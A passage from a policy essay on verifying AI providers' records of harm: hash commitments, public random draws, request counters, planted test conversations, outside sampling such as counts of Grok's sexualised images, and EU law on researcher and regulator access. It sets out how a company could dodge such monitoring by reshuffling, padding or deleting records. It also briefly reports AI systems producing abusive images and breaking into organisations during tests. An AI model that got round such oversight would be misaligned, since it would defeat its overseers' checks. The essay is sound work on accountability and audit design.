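*Best Practices for the Detection and Deterrence of Laboratory Fraud* (1997) describes several other safeguards that use a second measurement. The California Military Environmental Coordination Committee, whose members came from the armed forces, the EPA and California's regulators, wrote it after five major cases of laboratory fraud in the state. One laboratory's fraud had affected 28 military installations and cost about $5 million.

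A split sample goes to two laboratories. The first may know a second one exists, but not which samples it receives. A blind test sample contains a known amount of a substance. In a single-blind test, the laboratory knows it is being tested but doesn't know the right answer. In a double-blind test, the sample looks like all the others. The committee liked single-blind tests partly because laboratories assign experienced people to them. That may raise standards, but the result then reflects the laboratory's best work rather than its usual work.

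| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it misses | Counterpart for AI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Somebody opened the container later | A swap before sealing | A published hash |
| Custody form | Who held the sample, and when | A false entry by the person holding it | A signed log of who opened or changed a record |
| Split sample | Errors or fraud at one laboratory | Soil from the wrong place, since both halves match | A copy that the customer keeps |
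| Second sample from the same spot, taken by someone else | A swap by the first collector | A swap that both collectors agree on | A separate count of requests |
| Blind test sample | Errors or fraud at the laboratory | Anything the collectors do | Planted test conversations |

The committee warned against relying on any one of these checks. If two laboratories disagree about a split sample, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Reviews of the paperwork can miss fraud because a person who fakes data usually makes the paperwork look good, and some of the most impressive data packages had turned out to be the most fraudulent.

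Second measurements helped the Navy keep some of the results from Treasure Island, another former naval base in San Francisco Bay where Tetra Tech had worked. The U.S. Navy (2019) accepted the work at Building 233 there partly because California's health department had analysed split samples and partly because another contractor had done the follow-up work. For the retest of Parcel G at Hunters Point, the U.S. Navy (2018) planned to have third parties oversee the data collection and regulators take their own confirmation samples. These measures check the people who collect the data, which is where the earlier safeguards had failed.

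### Hashes, chains and trees

In Parcel B, each laboratory weighed what should have been the same soil, so mismatched weights suggested different bags. The check was crude, because a careful cheat could have matched the weights with a kitchen scale.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate a file's hash in a fraction of a second, but there is no publicly known practical way to create a second file with the same hash. If a company gives a reviewer the hash of a transcript today and the transcript itself next month, the reviewer can recalculate the hash and see whether anyone has changed even a comma.

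A company with a million transcripts would rather not hand over a million codes. One solution is a hash chain, in which each code also depends on the one before. With H for the hash function and four records *r*₁ to *r*₄:

*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *r*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *r*₃), *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, *r*₄).

If someone edits the second record, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ all change. A reviewer who wrote down *h*₄ on Friday will see on Monday that it no longer matches. But the reviewer's copy has to be somewhere the company can't reach. If the only copy of the chain is on the company's own server, an employee can edit *r*₂, quickly recalculate *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, and have a chain that passes every check. The employee could also delete the last two records, and the remaining chain would still be consistent.

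A chain is also slow to use for spot checks. To confirm one record near the beginning, a reviewer has to recalculate everything that came after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the codes in pairs:

| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Records | *a* = H(*r*₁), *b* = H(*r*₂), *c* = H(*r*₃), *d* = H(*r*₄) |
| Pairs | *e* = H(*a*, *b*), *f* = H(*c*, *d*) |
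| Root | H(*e*, *f*) |

The company publishes only the root. If a reviewer later asks for the third record, the company hands over *r*₃, *d* and *e*. The reviewer calculates *c* from the record, then *f* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *e* and *f*, and compares this root with the published one. If they match, the company had this record in third place when it published the root. The reviewer learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

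Doubling the number of records adds only one code to this check. For a million records, it takes 20 codes, or 1,280 characters. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to help catch wrongly issued website certificates.

### A draw that nobody can steer

A published root is a commitment, because it fixes a whole set of records without showing any of them. Combined with a public source of chance, it allows a draw that neither the company nor the reviewer can influence:

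1. Before the period begins, the company and the reviewer publish the rule for the draw: how many records from each stratum, and which future random value will decide.
2. When the period ends, the company numbers the records in each stratum, builds a Merkle tree for each, and publishes the roots and the number of records.
3. Afterwards, the random value appears. It might come from a televised lottery, or from a public service such as the one run by the standards agency NIST, which has published a new random number every minute.
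4. A fixed formula turns this value into record numbers. For instance, hash the random value together with the name of the stratum and the number 1, divide the result by the number of records, and add one to the remainder. Then do the same with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats.
5. The company opens those records, and the reviewer checks each against the root.

In the example with four records, the formula might give the number 3, and the company would have to produce *r*₃. Anyone can repeat the calculation, including a journalist without access to the records.

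The company has to commit to its records before it learns the random value. Otherwise, it could put the embarrassing transcripts in places that the formula skips. Calculating the record numbers from the root itself, without a lottery, would also let the company manipulate the sample. Nobody can predict the root, but the company could shuffle its records, calculate the new root, see which records it would have to open, and shuffle again if it disliked the result. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts show serious harm and the draw takes 3,000. About one shuffle in 20 would produce a sample with none of the harmful transcripts, and a computer could try 20 shuffles within a minute.

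The same arithmetic applies if the company can cancel a draw by declaring a technical fault and asking for a new random value. It would need about 20 faults to get a clean sample, or fewer if it would accept one harmful transcript instead of the expected three. The rule should therefore specify in advance how faults are handled. Combining two random sources, such as a lottery and NIST's service, also protects against tampering with either one.

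Now suppose that the company has committed to a million records and then alters or deletes 1,000 of them. The chance that a draw of 3,000 hits at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This holds only if a single missing record counts as a failure. Companies lose files for innocent reasons, so a reviewer might be inclined to excuse a few. With 1,000 records gone, the draw will contain three of them on average, and a reviewer who tolerated up to three would pass the company about 65% of the time. It is better to count every record the company can't produce as harmful until it explains the loss, and to publish the number of missing records.

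The random draw is unlikely to catch a handful of changes. If a company altered only ten of the million records, the draw would miss all ten about 97% of the time. But checking whether records have been altered is much easier than judging whether they are harmful. If the reviewer can run a program on the company's servers, it can recalculate the hash of every stored record and compare the result with the root, which would reveal even one altered comma. People need to read only the 3,000 sampled records for harm.

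The commitment can reveal only changes made after it is published. A company that publishes one root a month has up to a month to edit a record before then. If it publishes a root every hour, an employee who learns on Wednesday that a model did something terrible on Monday can no longer alter the record undetected. The commitment should also fix each record's stratum, because otherwise the company could move suspicious transcripts into a stratum from which the reviewer draws only one in 5,000.

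Hashing takes little storage or computation. For 100 million transcripts a month, the whole tree takes up about 6.4 gigabytes. If the average transcript is 20 kilobytes long, a single processor core could hash all of them in an hour or two. Reading takes far longer. One person spending five minutes on each transcript would need about six weeks to read 3,000.

### Records that never existed

The hash tree contains only records that were logged. The company can publish the tree's root on time, open every record in the draw and pass every check while a whole product runs without any logging. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting switched off both the biology filters and the record of what they would have flagged, yet a commitment to the flag log would still have been valid. The seals at Hunters Point had the same weakness, because they would have protected clean dirt as well as any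 other sample.

No single method closes this gap, but several narrow it.

The EPA's regional coordinators give sampling teams a range of numbers in advance, and the teams may use each number only once. An AI provider can likewise give every request a sequence number as it arrives, before any other software decides whether to log it. If the records jump from 5,016 to 5,018, somebody has to explain what happened to 5,017. The counter must be separate from the logging software, since a fault that stops the logging could otherwise stop the counting too. Gaps in the numbers won't reveal missing requests from a product that bypasses the counter.

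Comparing the committed transcripts with the servers' count of generated text would have helped with Anthropic's unlisted platforms, because it can reveal that a whole product is missing, but it is too coarse to reveal a missing conversation. Suppose a provider's servers generate 400 billion words in a month and its committed transcripts contain 398 billion. The missing 0.5% is about a million conversations of 2,000 words. The gap could have innocent causes, such as crashed requests and customers whose contracts forbid storage, and it might normally vary between 0.4% and 0.6%. If someone removed 1,000 conversations, the gap would grow by 0.0005 percentage points, and nobody would notice.

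Billing records are a useful second total because the company loses revenue if it undercounts and gets customer complaints if it overcounts. But nobody sends an invoice for test runs or for use by staff and contractors, which is where Anthropic's monitoring failed. To check these, the reviewer needs the computing total, which the company measures itself.

Totals also guard against padding. A company could halve its apparent rate of harm by adding a million invented, harmless conversations to a million real ones before it commits. The hashes would be valid, but the transcripts would contain about twice as much text as the servers produced.

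A provider could send a signed receipt with each answer, containing the hash of the exchange. The customer can later check that this hash is in the published tree, and can prove the omission if it isn't. If the provider leaves out 1,000 exchanges and customers check a random 1% of all receipts, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. However, this depends on customers wanting the record to exist. A hospital that suspects an AI system of giving dangerous advice will check, but someone who used the system to plan a burglary won't, so a provider could leave out records of misuse at little risk. Receipts are therefore much better for monitoring incidents than misuse.

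**Planted test cases.** An outside reviewer can open ordinary accounts, send requests that the company's monitors should flag, and later look for them in the committed records. This is the same double-blind test that laboratories use, and it checks logging, flagging and human review together. If all of 60 planted conversations turn up, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the system loses fewer than about 5% of such conversations. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require planting 3,000 and finding them all. These numbers apply to each channel separately.

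The California Military Environmental Coordination Committee noted that test samples can't always be disguised as routine ones. Planted conversations have a similar problem, since new accounts that send only forbidden requests may look odd. The reviewer should also be able to prove afterwards which conversations were planted, so that the company can't dismiss a real case as a test. The reviewer could do this by publishing a hash of the list of planted conversations before sending the first message.

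**Trusted hardware.** Some processors have a protected area that can produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. If the program that answers requests also writes the log, an outsider can check the signature to confirm that nobody has swapped in a version that doesn't log. In principle this is the strongest of the five methods, because it covers the moment the record is created. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and understand the program. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken several such designs, and an AI provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has that access at any time. The signature also doesn't cover a second set of servers that the outsider doesn't know about.

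The counter and the totals are a good place for a provider to start. They require few resources and would catch the largest failures documented so far, which involved whole platforms and sets of evaluations rather than single transcripts.

### An audit trail for language models

Ojewale and colleagues have built a tamper-evident log for AI systems. Their open-source Python prototype adds small pieces of software called emitters to developers' existing tools. One emitter records the settings and results of training runs, and another records each request to a deployed model. The events are stored in a text file as a SHA-256 hash chain. A checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first place where the hashes don't match.

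The design records human decisions in the same chain as technical events. When somebody approves a model for release or waives a safety check, a command-line tool prompts for the person's name, the reason and the scope, and records them. This makes some omissions visible. For example, if the rules require an approval before every release, a program can look for releases without one.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a hospital's doctors use an AI assistant to draft their notes, and months later the safety office finds that several patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. The log would show which version of the assistant each unit was using, when somebody changed its instructions, and who approved the change. Someone would still have to read the patients' charts to find out whether the assistant caused the delays.

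The assistant in this example comes from an outside vendor, so half of the history is in the vendor's files. The hospital and the vendor may not want to show each other everything. The paper suggests that each publish signed pointers, which are references to entries in its own log plus a few harmless details, such as a version number and a hash. The hospital can then confirm that the vendor's entry exists and hasn't changed, without reading it.

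The paper overstates what the prototype's basic form can detect when it says that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. The chain is in an ordinary file, and whoever controls the file can rewrite it from the beginning or cut off its end. The paper mentions the remedy, registering the hashes with an outside timestamping service, but treats it as an option for stronger versions. This outside copy is essential when a company keeps a log to defend itself against outsiders' suspicions. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully describes a verified log as complete only "relative to the stored log".

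The prototype shows that such logging fits into existing tools with few changes. Its authors expect modest overhead, which is plausible because hashing takes little computation, but they also list scale among the open challenges. They call it a proof of concept, not a full governance platform, so it shouldn't count as a system in use. It also lacks a random draw, which a provider could add by collecting the log's entries in a Merkle tree at regular intervals and publishing the root.

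AI agents will be harder to log than chatbots. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing an incident, and that preserving enough context is difficult when several agents work together. If one agent starts five others and each calls tools on different companies' servers, the records of a single run could be spread across a dozen logs. The signed pointers would help connect these records, provided every agent passes on a common identifier.

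### Privacy and the duty to delete

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with the need to delete people's data. Providers promise to erase most conversations after a set time, users may delete their own, and data protection laws in Europe and elsewhere give people a right to erasure in many cases. But if a provider removes one record from a simple hash chain, every later check fails, just as it would if somebody had tampered with the chain.

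The usual solution is to keep only the hashes in the permanent log and store the conversations separately. When a user deletes a conversation, its text disappears, but its hash stays in the tree and the other records can still be checked. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues does this for deployed models. By default it records the hash of each request and answer, the time taken and similar details, and it can hide the short text preview. Any full text that is kept belongs in a better protected system.

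Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a long conversation, but someone could guess a short message. If a user's entire message was "Am I pregnant?", anyone with access to the log could hash that sentence and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. When the user deletes the conversation, the provider also erases the salt, so nobody can use the remaining hash to check guesses. Whether the hash still legally counts as personal data may depend on what else the log records about the person. A time, an account number and a hospital's name could identify a patient without any text. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes.

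The separate store also makes it possible to open only part of a record. If the provider hashes the user's message, the model's answer, the tool calls and the account details separately, and combines the four codes as in the example above, a reviewer can check the tool calls against the root without learning whose account it was.

Deletion limits how long the provider can wait before the draw. If records are deleted after 30 days and the draw takes place at the end of each month, the records from the first days of the month would be disappearing just as the reviewer asked for them. The provider could instead draw records every week and keep the chosen ones until someone has read them. For customers with zero data retention, the provider would have only the hash and perhaps the monitor's verdict. The customer might still have the text, and could show it to the reviewer if the contract allowed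 the reviewer to ask for it.

If users are allowed to delete conversations, a company can also blame them for transcripts it removed itself. Suppose users delete 2% of their conversations between the commitment and the draw. A sample of 3,000 should then contain about 60 gaps, give or take 15, so a reviewer would have good reason to question a sample with 100. But if the company had also removed 1,000 harmful transcripts from a million, the expected number of gaps would rise only to about 63, well within the range of chance.

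The reviewer therefore needs separate evidence for each gap. The system that handles users' accounts can log every deletion request as it arrives and commit to that log too, so that the company can't invent a request after it has seen the draw. If the company says it deleted a record on schedule, the record's age is enough evidence. The company could also keep the monitor's score after the text is gone, if the law permits. Suppose 5% of all conversations have a high score, so the reviewer expects three among the 60 gaps but finds 18. The company might have deleted the evidence, or people who misuse an AI system might delete their conversations sooner than others do. Only the log of requests could help the reviewer tell these explanations apart.

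## Sampling from outside, without the company's help

Hashes, counters and public draws work only if the company agrees to set them up. Sampling from outside doesn't require that agreement, just as Flint residents in 2015 could collect water from their own taps without access to the city's records.

That August they did so with Marc Edwards's team at Virginia Tech. The university planned the sampling, analyzed the water and provided the money, while residents let their homes be sampled and did much of the work. Each kit held three bottles, one for the first water drawn after the tap had been off for at least six hours and two for water drawn after it had run for a while. The instructions left out the pre-flushing that the city had asked for.

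About 270 homes took part, nearly four times as many as in the city's latest round. The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb, compared with the city's official figure of 13 ppb or less. Truthdig's *Fraudulence in Flint* gives 277 homes and 20.8 ppb for the same round. The two percentiles may be based on different selections of homes, but both are well above the action level of 15 ppb.

People with discoloured water or sick children may have been more eager to volunteer, so the sample was poor for estimating the average home's lead level. But it was enough to refute the claim that Flint had no problem, because about 27 of the homes had more than 26.8 ppb, and volunteering could not have raised their lead levels.

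The residents and the scientists presented the results at a press conference on September 15, which the team's blog, Flint Water Study, recounts in *Trial by Ordeal within an Academic Bonfire of the Vanities*. Researchers at Hurley Medical Center separately found that lead levels in some children's blood had risen. On October 1 the authorities issued a health advisory, and two weeks later Flint went back to buying Detroit's water. The blood tests were valuable because they didn't depend on the water study's bottles, volunteers or laboratory, so a flaw in one study would not have explained the other's results.

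### The 34 homes behind the all-clear

Edwards's team ran four more rounds of tests, this time in 138 homes and with about $168,000 from the EPA. In September 2017 he announced that lead levels were back to normal for a city with old lead pipes; the 90th percentile in his team's samples was 8.3 ppb.

That figure came from only 34 of the 138 homes, Truthdig reported. Edwards was imitating the official test, in which at least half of the homes must have lead service lines. He used 17 homes that he believed had lead lines and 17 randomly chosen older homes without lead pipes.

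Thirty-four homes is a small sample for this purpose. Even if 15% of such homes had been above the action level, a random 34 would have passed about 23% of the time. Edwards also could not be sure that the 17 lead lines were in fact lead. He relied on a map, and the researcher in charge of it said that 11,000 to 13,000 homes had no code for their service line. Crews who dug where they expected lead found copper 22% of the time.

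Edwards replied that the rules let utilities rely on imperfect records, which he disliked too, and that his study was never an official test. He had also repeatedly redrawn the 17 homes without lead pipes to see how much the result changed. This check is sensible but tests only half the sample, because the 17 homes with supposed lead lines stayed the same in every draw.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Truthdig argues that a city of more than 100,000 people needed at least 50 homes even under the reduced schedule that Edwards followed. The 2010 census did put the population above 100,000, but the state was already using newer estimates below that, which required only 30 homes. Truthdig also objects that two of the five rounds took place in March and November, when lead levels tend to be lower, but the all-clear was based on a round in August.

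The best evidence on whether he was right came from Susan Masten of Michigan State University, who tested 92 homes between August 2017 and March 2018. A legal settlement let the groups who had sued the state monitor her work. The 90th percentile of her lead readings was 4 ppb. She used the same flawed map, but even if 20 of her 92 homes had copper lines and all nine or so readings above 4 ppb came from the other 72, seven in eight of those 72 would still have been at 4 ppb or less. Flint's water very probably met the federal standard by then, although no amount of lead is known to be safe.

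Outsiders can also err in the other direction. Edwards's team accused an environmental group, Water Defense, of alarming residents in 2016 with samples from water heaters and garden taps, which nobody drinks from and which tend to contain more lead. An independent sampler has no official figure to protect, but may have a reputation, a cause or a grant to protect. Edwards had at least published how he chose his 34 homes, so a journalist could question the selection. Outsiders who sample AI systems should also publish their sampling rules, preferably before they have results.

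### Counting Grok's public images

Most AI systems answer in private, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also has a public account on X, where anyone can ask it to alter a picture or see what it posts. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The New York Times counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

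The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated how many of the images Grok publicly posted on X were sexualised. Grok posted about 4.6 million images over eleven days from December 29, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH drew 20,000 of them at random. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged each image's realism and sexual content, and the apparent age of the person shown. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, said the sample was "manually reviewed".

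The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images, so

estimated total = 12,995/20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million.

Chance alone adds little uncertainty to this. With 20,000 random images, the 95% interval is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or 30,000 images.

Errors by the classifier could matter much more. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that get flagged):

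F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the model's precision and recall are both 95%, its false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate is right. But its F1 score would also be 95% if it caught every sexualised image and 9.5% of its flags were wrong. The true total would then be 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms but missed 9.5% of the sexualised images, the score would be the same and the total would be 3.3 million. The possible error from the model is therefore about ten times the error from sampling. Careful manual review would have helped reduce it, depending on how many images people checked, but collecting another 20,000 images would not.

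The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which extrapolates to a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone makes the plausible range 19,000 to 28,000. Manual review was essential here, because if the classifier had wrongly put one in 400 of the other images in this group, half of the 101 would have been mistakes. But even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell whether someone is 17 or 19.

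CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, to include anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A fitness model who asked Grok to put her own picture in a bikini would count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't say how many of the people had consented. According to Newswav, it also couldn't distinguish edited photographs from images of invented people.

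Other outsiders counted at about the same time:

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | From December 29, for eleven days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women, counted conservatively | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

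The third row comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, which warned against generalising beyond the images it had collected. TechSpot reported a fourth figure, 85%, from the researcher Genevieve Oh.

The Times and CCDH disagree less than their figures of 41% and 65% suggest. Conger and colleagues estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and Newswav reports that CCDH's total included almost two million images showing women. Much of the gap may therefore come from whom each counted.

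X and xAI didn't answer the Times's requests for comment. An X spokesperson had said earlier that the company removes illegal content and suspends the accounts behind it. The spokesperson gave no count, although X could have checked the estimate against its own records within days.

X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on January 8 or 9 and tightened the rules again the following week. By January 13–14, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Anyone sampling only public posts on X would have seen the problem shrink sharply, without knowing how much of it had moved to the website and app.

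### Donated chats, test accounts and incident databases

Since most conversations with AI systems are private, outsiders sometimes ask users to share theirs. Anthropic's research partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Marsh explains in *Sexualized images on X* that the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch collects users' reports of tools that undress people in photographs.

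Donated chats are good for finding problems nobody had thought of, but they can be very misleading about how common problems are. Suppose 1% of conversations contain bad medical advice and 2% of users donate their chats, but 10% of those who got bad advice donate because they are angry. Bad advice will then appear in nearly 5% of the donated chats. If another 1% of conversations are attempts at fraud, but only one fraudster in 1,000 donates, fraud will appear in 0.05%. The two problems are equally common, yet bad advice looks about a hundred times as common as fraud. It would be better to recruit a random panel of users first and then ask each of them for all their chats, though fraudsters would probably still decline.

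Researchers can avoid waiting for donations by opening accounts and making the requests themselves, as AI Forensics did with Grok's website and app. This can show within an afternoon that a safeguard doesn't work. It can't show how much harm results, because

harmful outputs = harmful requests × share that the model fulfils,

and test accounts measure only the last term. If a provider cuts that share from 20% to 2% while harmful requests increase tenfold, the tests will show a great improvement and the public will encounter as much harm as before. The result also depends on who words the requests. In January, Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards, so a tester who tried only the first would have reported success. And some tests could be crimes, since a researcher who got a model to produce sexual images of children would have created them.

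Incident databases start from harm that somebody has noticed. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects reports from news media it considers reputable, while the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, also accept submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage contributors. This increases coverage, but the yearly number of incidents can also rise because a few volunteers had more time. Famous companies and shocking stories are likely to be over-represented, and a clerk whose loan application an algorithm quietly rejected will probably never appear.

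OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry covering about 3 million images, so a count of incidents gives them the same weight as one faulty translation. The AI-written summary also calls the images non-consensual, which CCDH had not established for the total. Many of them undoubtedly were, but someone who relied on the database would take 3 million as the number of non-consensual images, which nobody had measured.

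Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. If one lists 200 incidents from a given year, the other lists 150, and 60 are in both, then the second database has caught 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also caught 30% of all incidents that year, there were 150/0.3 = 500, and 210 of them are in neither database. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. With incident databases the estimate is probably too low, because both depend on the same newspapers and so tend to catch the same cases.

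### How a company can close the window

None of these methods reaches most business use or the agents that a company runs internally. For example, outsiders could not have discovered the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Harm sometimes leaves traces with its victims, but they may not notice, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude broke into during tests.

A company can also use its terms of use to take away access that outsiders already have. X's terms prohibited scraping, the automatic copying of public posts. In 2023 the company sued CCDH over data showing a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the network. A court dismissed the case, and X's appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. A small research group may avoid a project that could end in years of litigation, even if it would probably win.

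According to Marsh, researchers must accept burdensome rules to use Meta's data tool, and some of those rules make it harder to report the violations they find. Meta also blocks searches for words such as "nudify". Like the sweeps of Meta's Ad Library, this can protect users but spoil a measurement, because it keeps customers from finding such tools and stops researchers from counting them with the obvious search.

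A provider can end outside sampling without meaning to. If it moves image generation from a public feed to a private app, perhaps because users want privacy, outsiders can no longer sample the images. The provider could announce such changes in advance and publish its own count of harmful images for the months before and after, so that people don't mistake a fall in the outside count for an improvement.

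### Researcher access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to online platforms and search engines, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profits, can demand data that is publicly accessible on such a service. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can also request other data if they need it to study what the law calls systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to minors. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

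Companies have treated these rights very differently. AlgorithmWatch asked several of them for data on tools that undress people in images. Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly easy. X refused the request, made in June 2025, saying it had nothing to do with systemic risks in the EU. Marsh writes that X had used the same text to reject many other applications, and that nobody answered AlgorithmWatch's complaint. The refusal is hard to defend, since the law's list of systemic risks includes gender-based violence. Six months later, Grok was producing millions of such images on X.

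In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. X was fined for denying researchers access to public data, for a lack of transparency, and for its misleading blue checkmarks for "verified" accounts, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X appealed in February. In September 2026 the US government announced it would join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

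Meanwhile, X submitted a compliance plan to the Commission, promising to screen applications faster, charge nothing for the data, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public posts. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission accepted the plan with clarifications and gave X six months to carry it out. If X meets that deadline, AlgorithmWatch will have waited about a year and a half for the data, although anyone with an X account could already view the posts individually.

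It is unsettled whether these rights extend to chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with duties that begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The decision rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they acknowledge that this is not yet certain. Snapchat is a less encouraging precedent, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service.

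Even a generous reading of the act would leave large gaps. The right to public data will be of little use for a product whose conversations are almost all private. Vetted access could be more useful, and AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But the company still extracts the data, so researchers would have to check whether they had received a representative sample. The act probably doesn't cover models that businesses use through an API, since these are neither platforms nor search engines.

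### When inside and outside figures disagree

An outside sample can be useful even if it is no better than the company's own. Satellites are less precise than the official air monitors, but comparing their readings showed where to investigate.

Suppose the provider of an image generator reports that 0.1% of its images are abusive, and outsiders find 2% among those that users post publicly. The provider could fairly object that the outsiders looked only at public posts. But if 4% of all images are public, they contribute 0.04 × 2% = 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. For the reported 0.1% to be right, the other 96% can contribute only 0.02 points, so about one private image in 4,800 would be abusive, compared with one public image in 50.

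That might be true if people make abusive images mainly to show them off. It seems more likely that the provider's monitor misses most of the abuse in private use, where no stranger will report it. A reviewer with inside access could find out by examining a random sample of private images, which the comparison has shown are the ones to check. Before that, both sides need to apply the same definition to the same period, because the gap between their figures may only reflect that one counts swimwear and the other counts only nudity.

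Agreement between two estimates is reassuring only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Edwards and Masten both got low lead readings in Flint, but both used the same incomplete map to identify lead service lines. CCDH used an OpenAI model to classify Grok's images, and the Times appears to have used another OpenAI model, so both could have made the same errors. Having people classify a few hundred images without seeing the models' labels would be a better check on both estimates than a third estimate from OpenAI's software.

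## What the law says about who chooses the sample

Outsiders who suspect that a company undercounts harm in private conversations can't check without its cooperation unless a law gives them access, and few laws do. The table covers the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, two US state laws on the most capable models, and the bills before Congress, with the US Clean Water Act for comparison.

| Regime | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who decides what is logged | Who decides what is reviewed | Who decides what counts as an incident | Who may draw records independently |
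|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider, for purposes the Act sets | Provider and deployer | The Act defines it; the provider judges each case first | National authorities can demand logs |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Law, in force | Provider | Provider | The same | No routine draw; the European Commission can demand information and test the model |
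| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Provider | Provider | The same | Outside evaluators get the model, not users' records |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Provider | Provider | The law defines it; the provider judges each case first | No specific right |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, but duties start in January 2027 | Provider | Provider | California's definition | No specific right |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | Open | Open | Open | One draft would put government evaluators inside companies |
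| US Clean Water Act | Law since 1972 | The permit | The permit | The permit's limits | Government inspectors |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or grades students. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't list what the logs must contain for most of these systems.

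Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. An auditor who arrived after three months would still find these logs, whereas API conversations today are often no longer available by then.

The Act is much vaguer about reading the logs. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance "actively and systematically", in proportion to the risk. Neither article sets a sampling rate or requires a random draw. A provider could store every log, read only those linked to complaints, and argue that this was proportionate.

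The duties can also fall on a company that lacks the information needed to meet them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance staff on a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that builds the recruitment system must comply with the high-risk rules, even if the model's supplier won't share technical details. If the supplier updated its model without telling the firm and women's scores fell, the firm's logs would show the lower scores but perhaps not the update that caused them.

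Authorities have stronger powers than outside researchers. Article 21 lets them demand the logs a provider controls, if they give reasons. EU market-surveillance law also lets them inspect without warning and obtain products under a false identity. A company that answers a request with misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. An authority could use these powers to draw its own random sample, but nothing obliges it to, and it might wait for a complaint before asking for logs.

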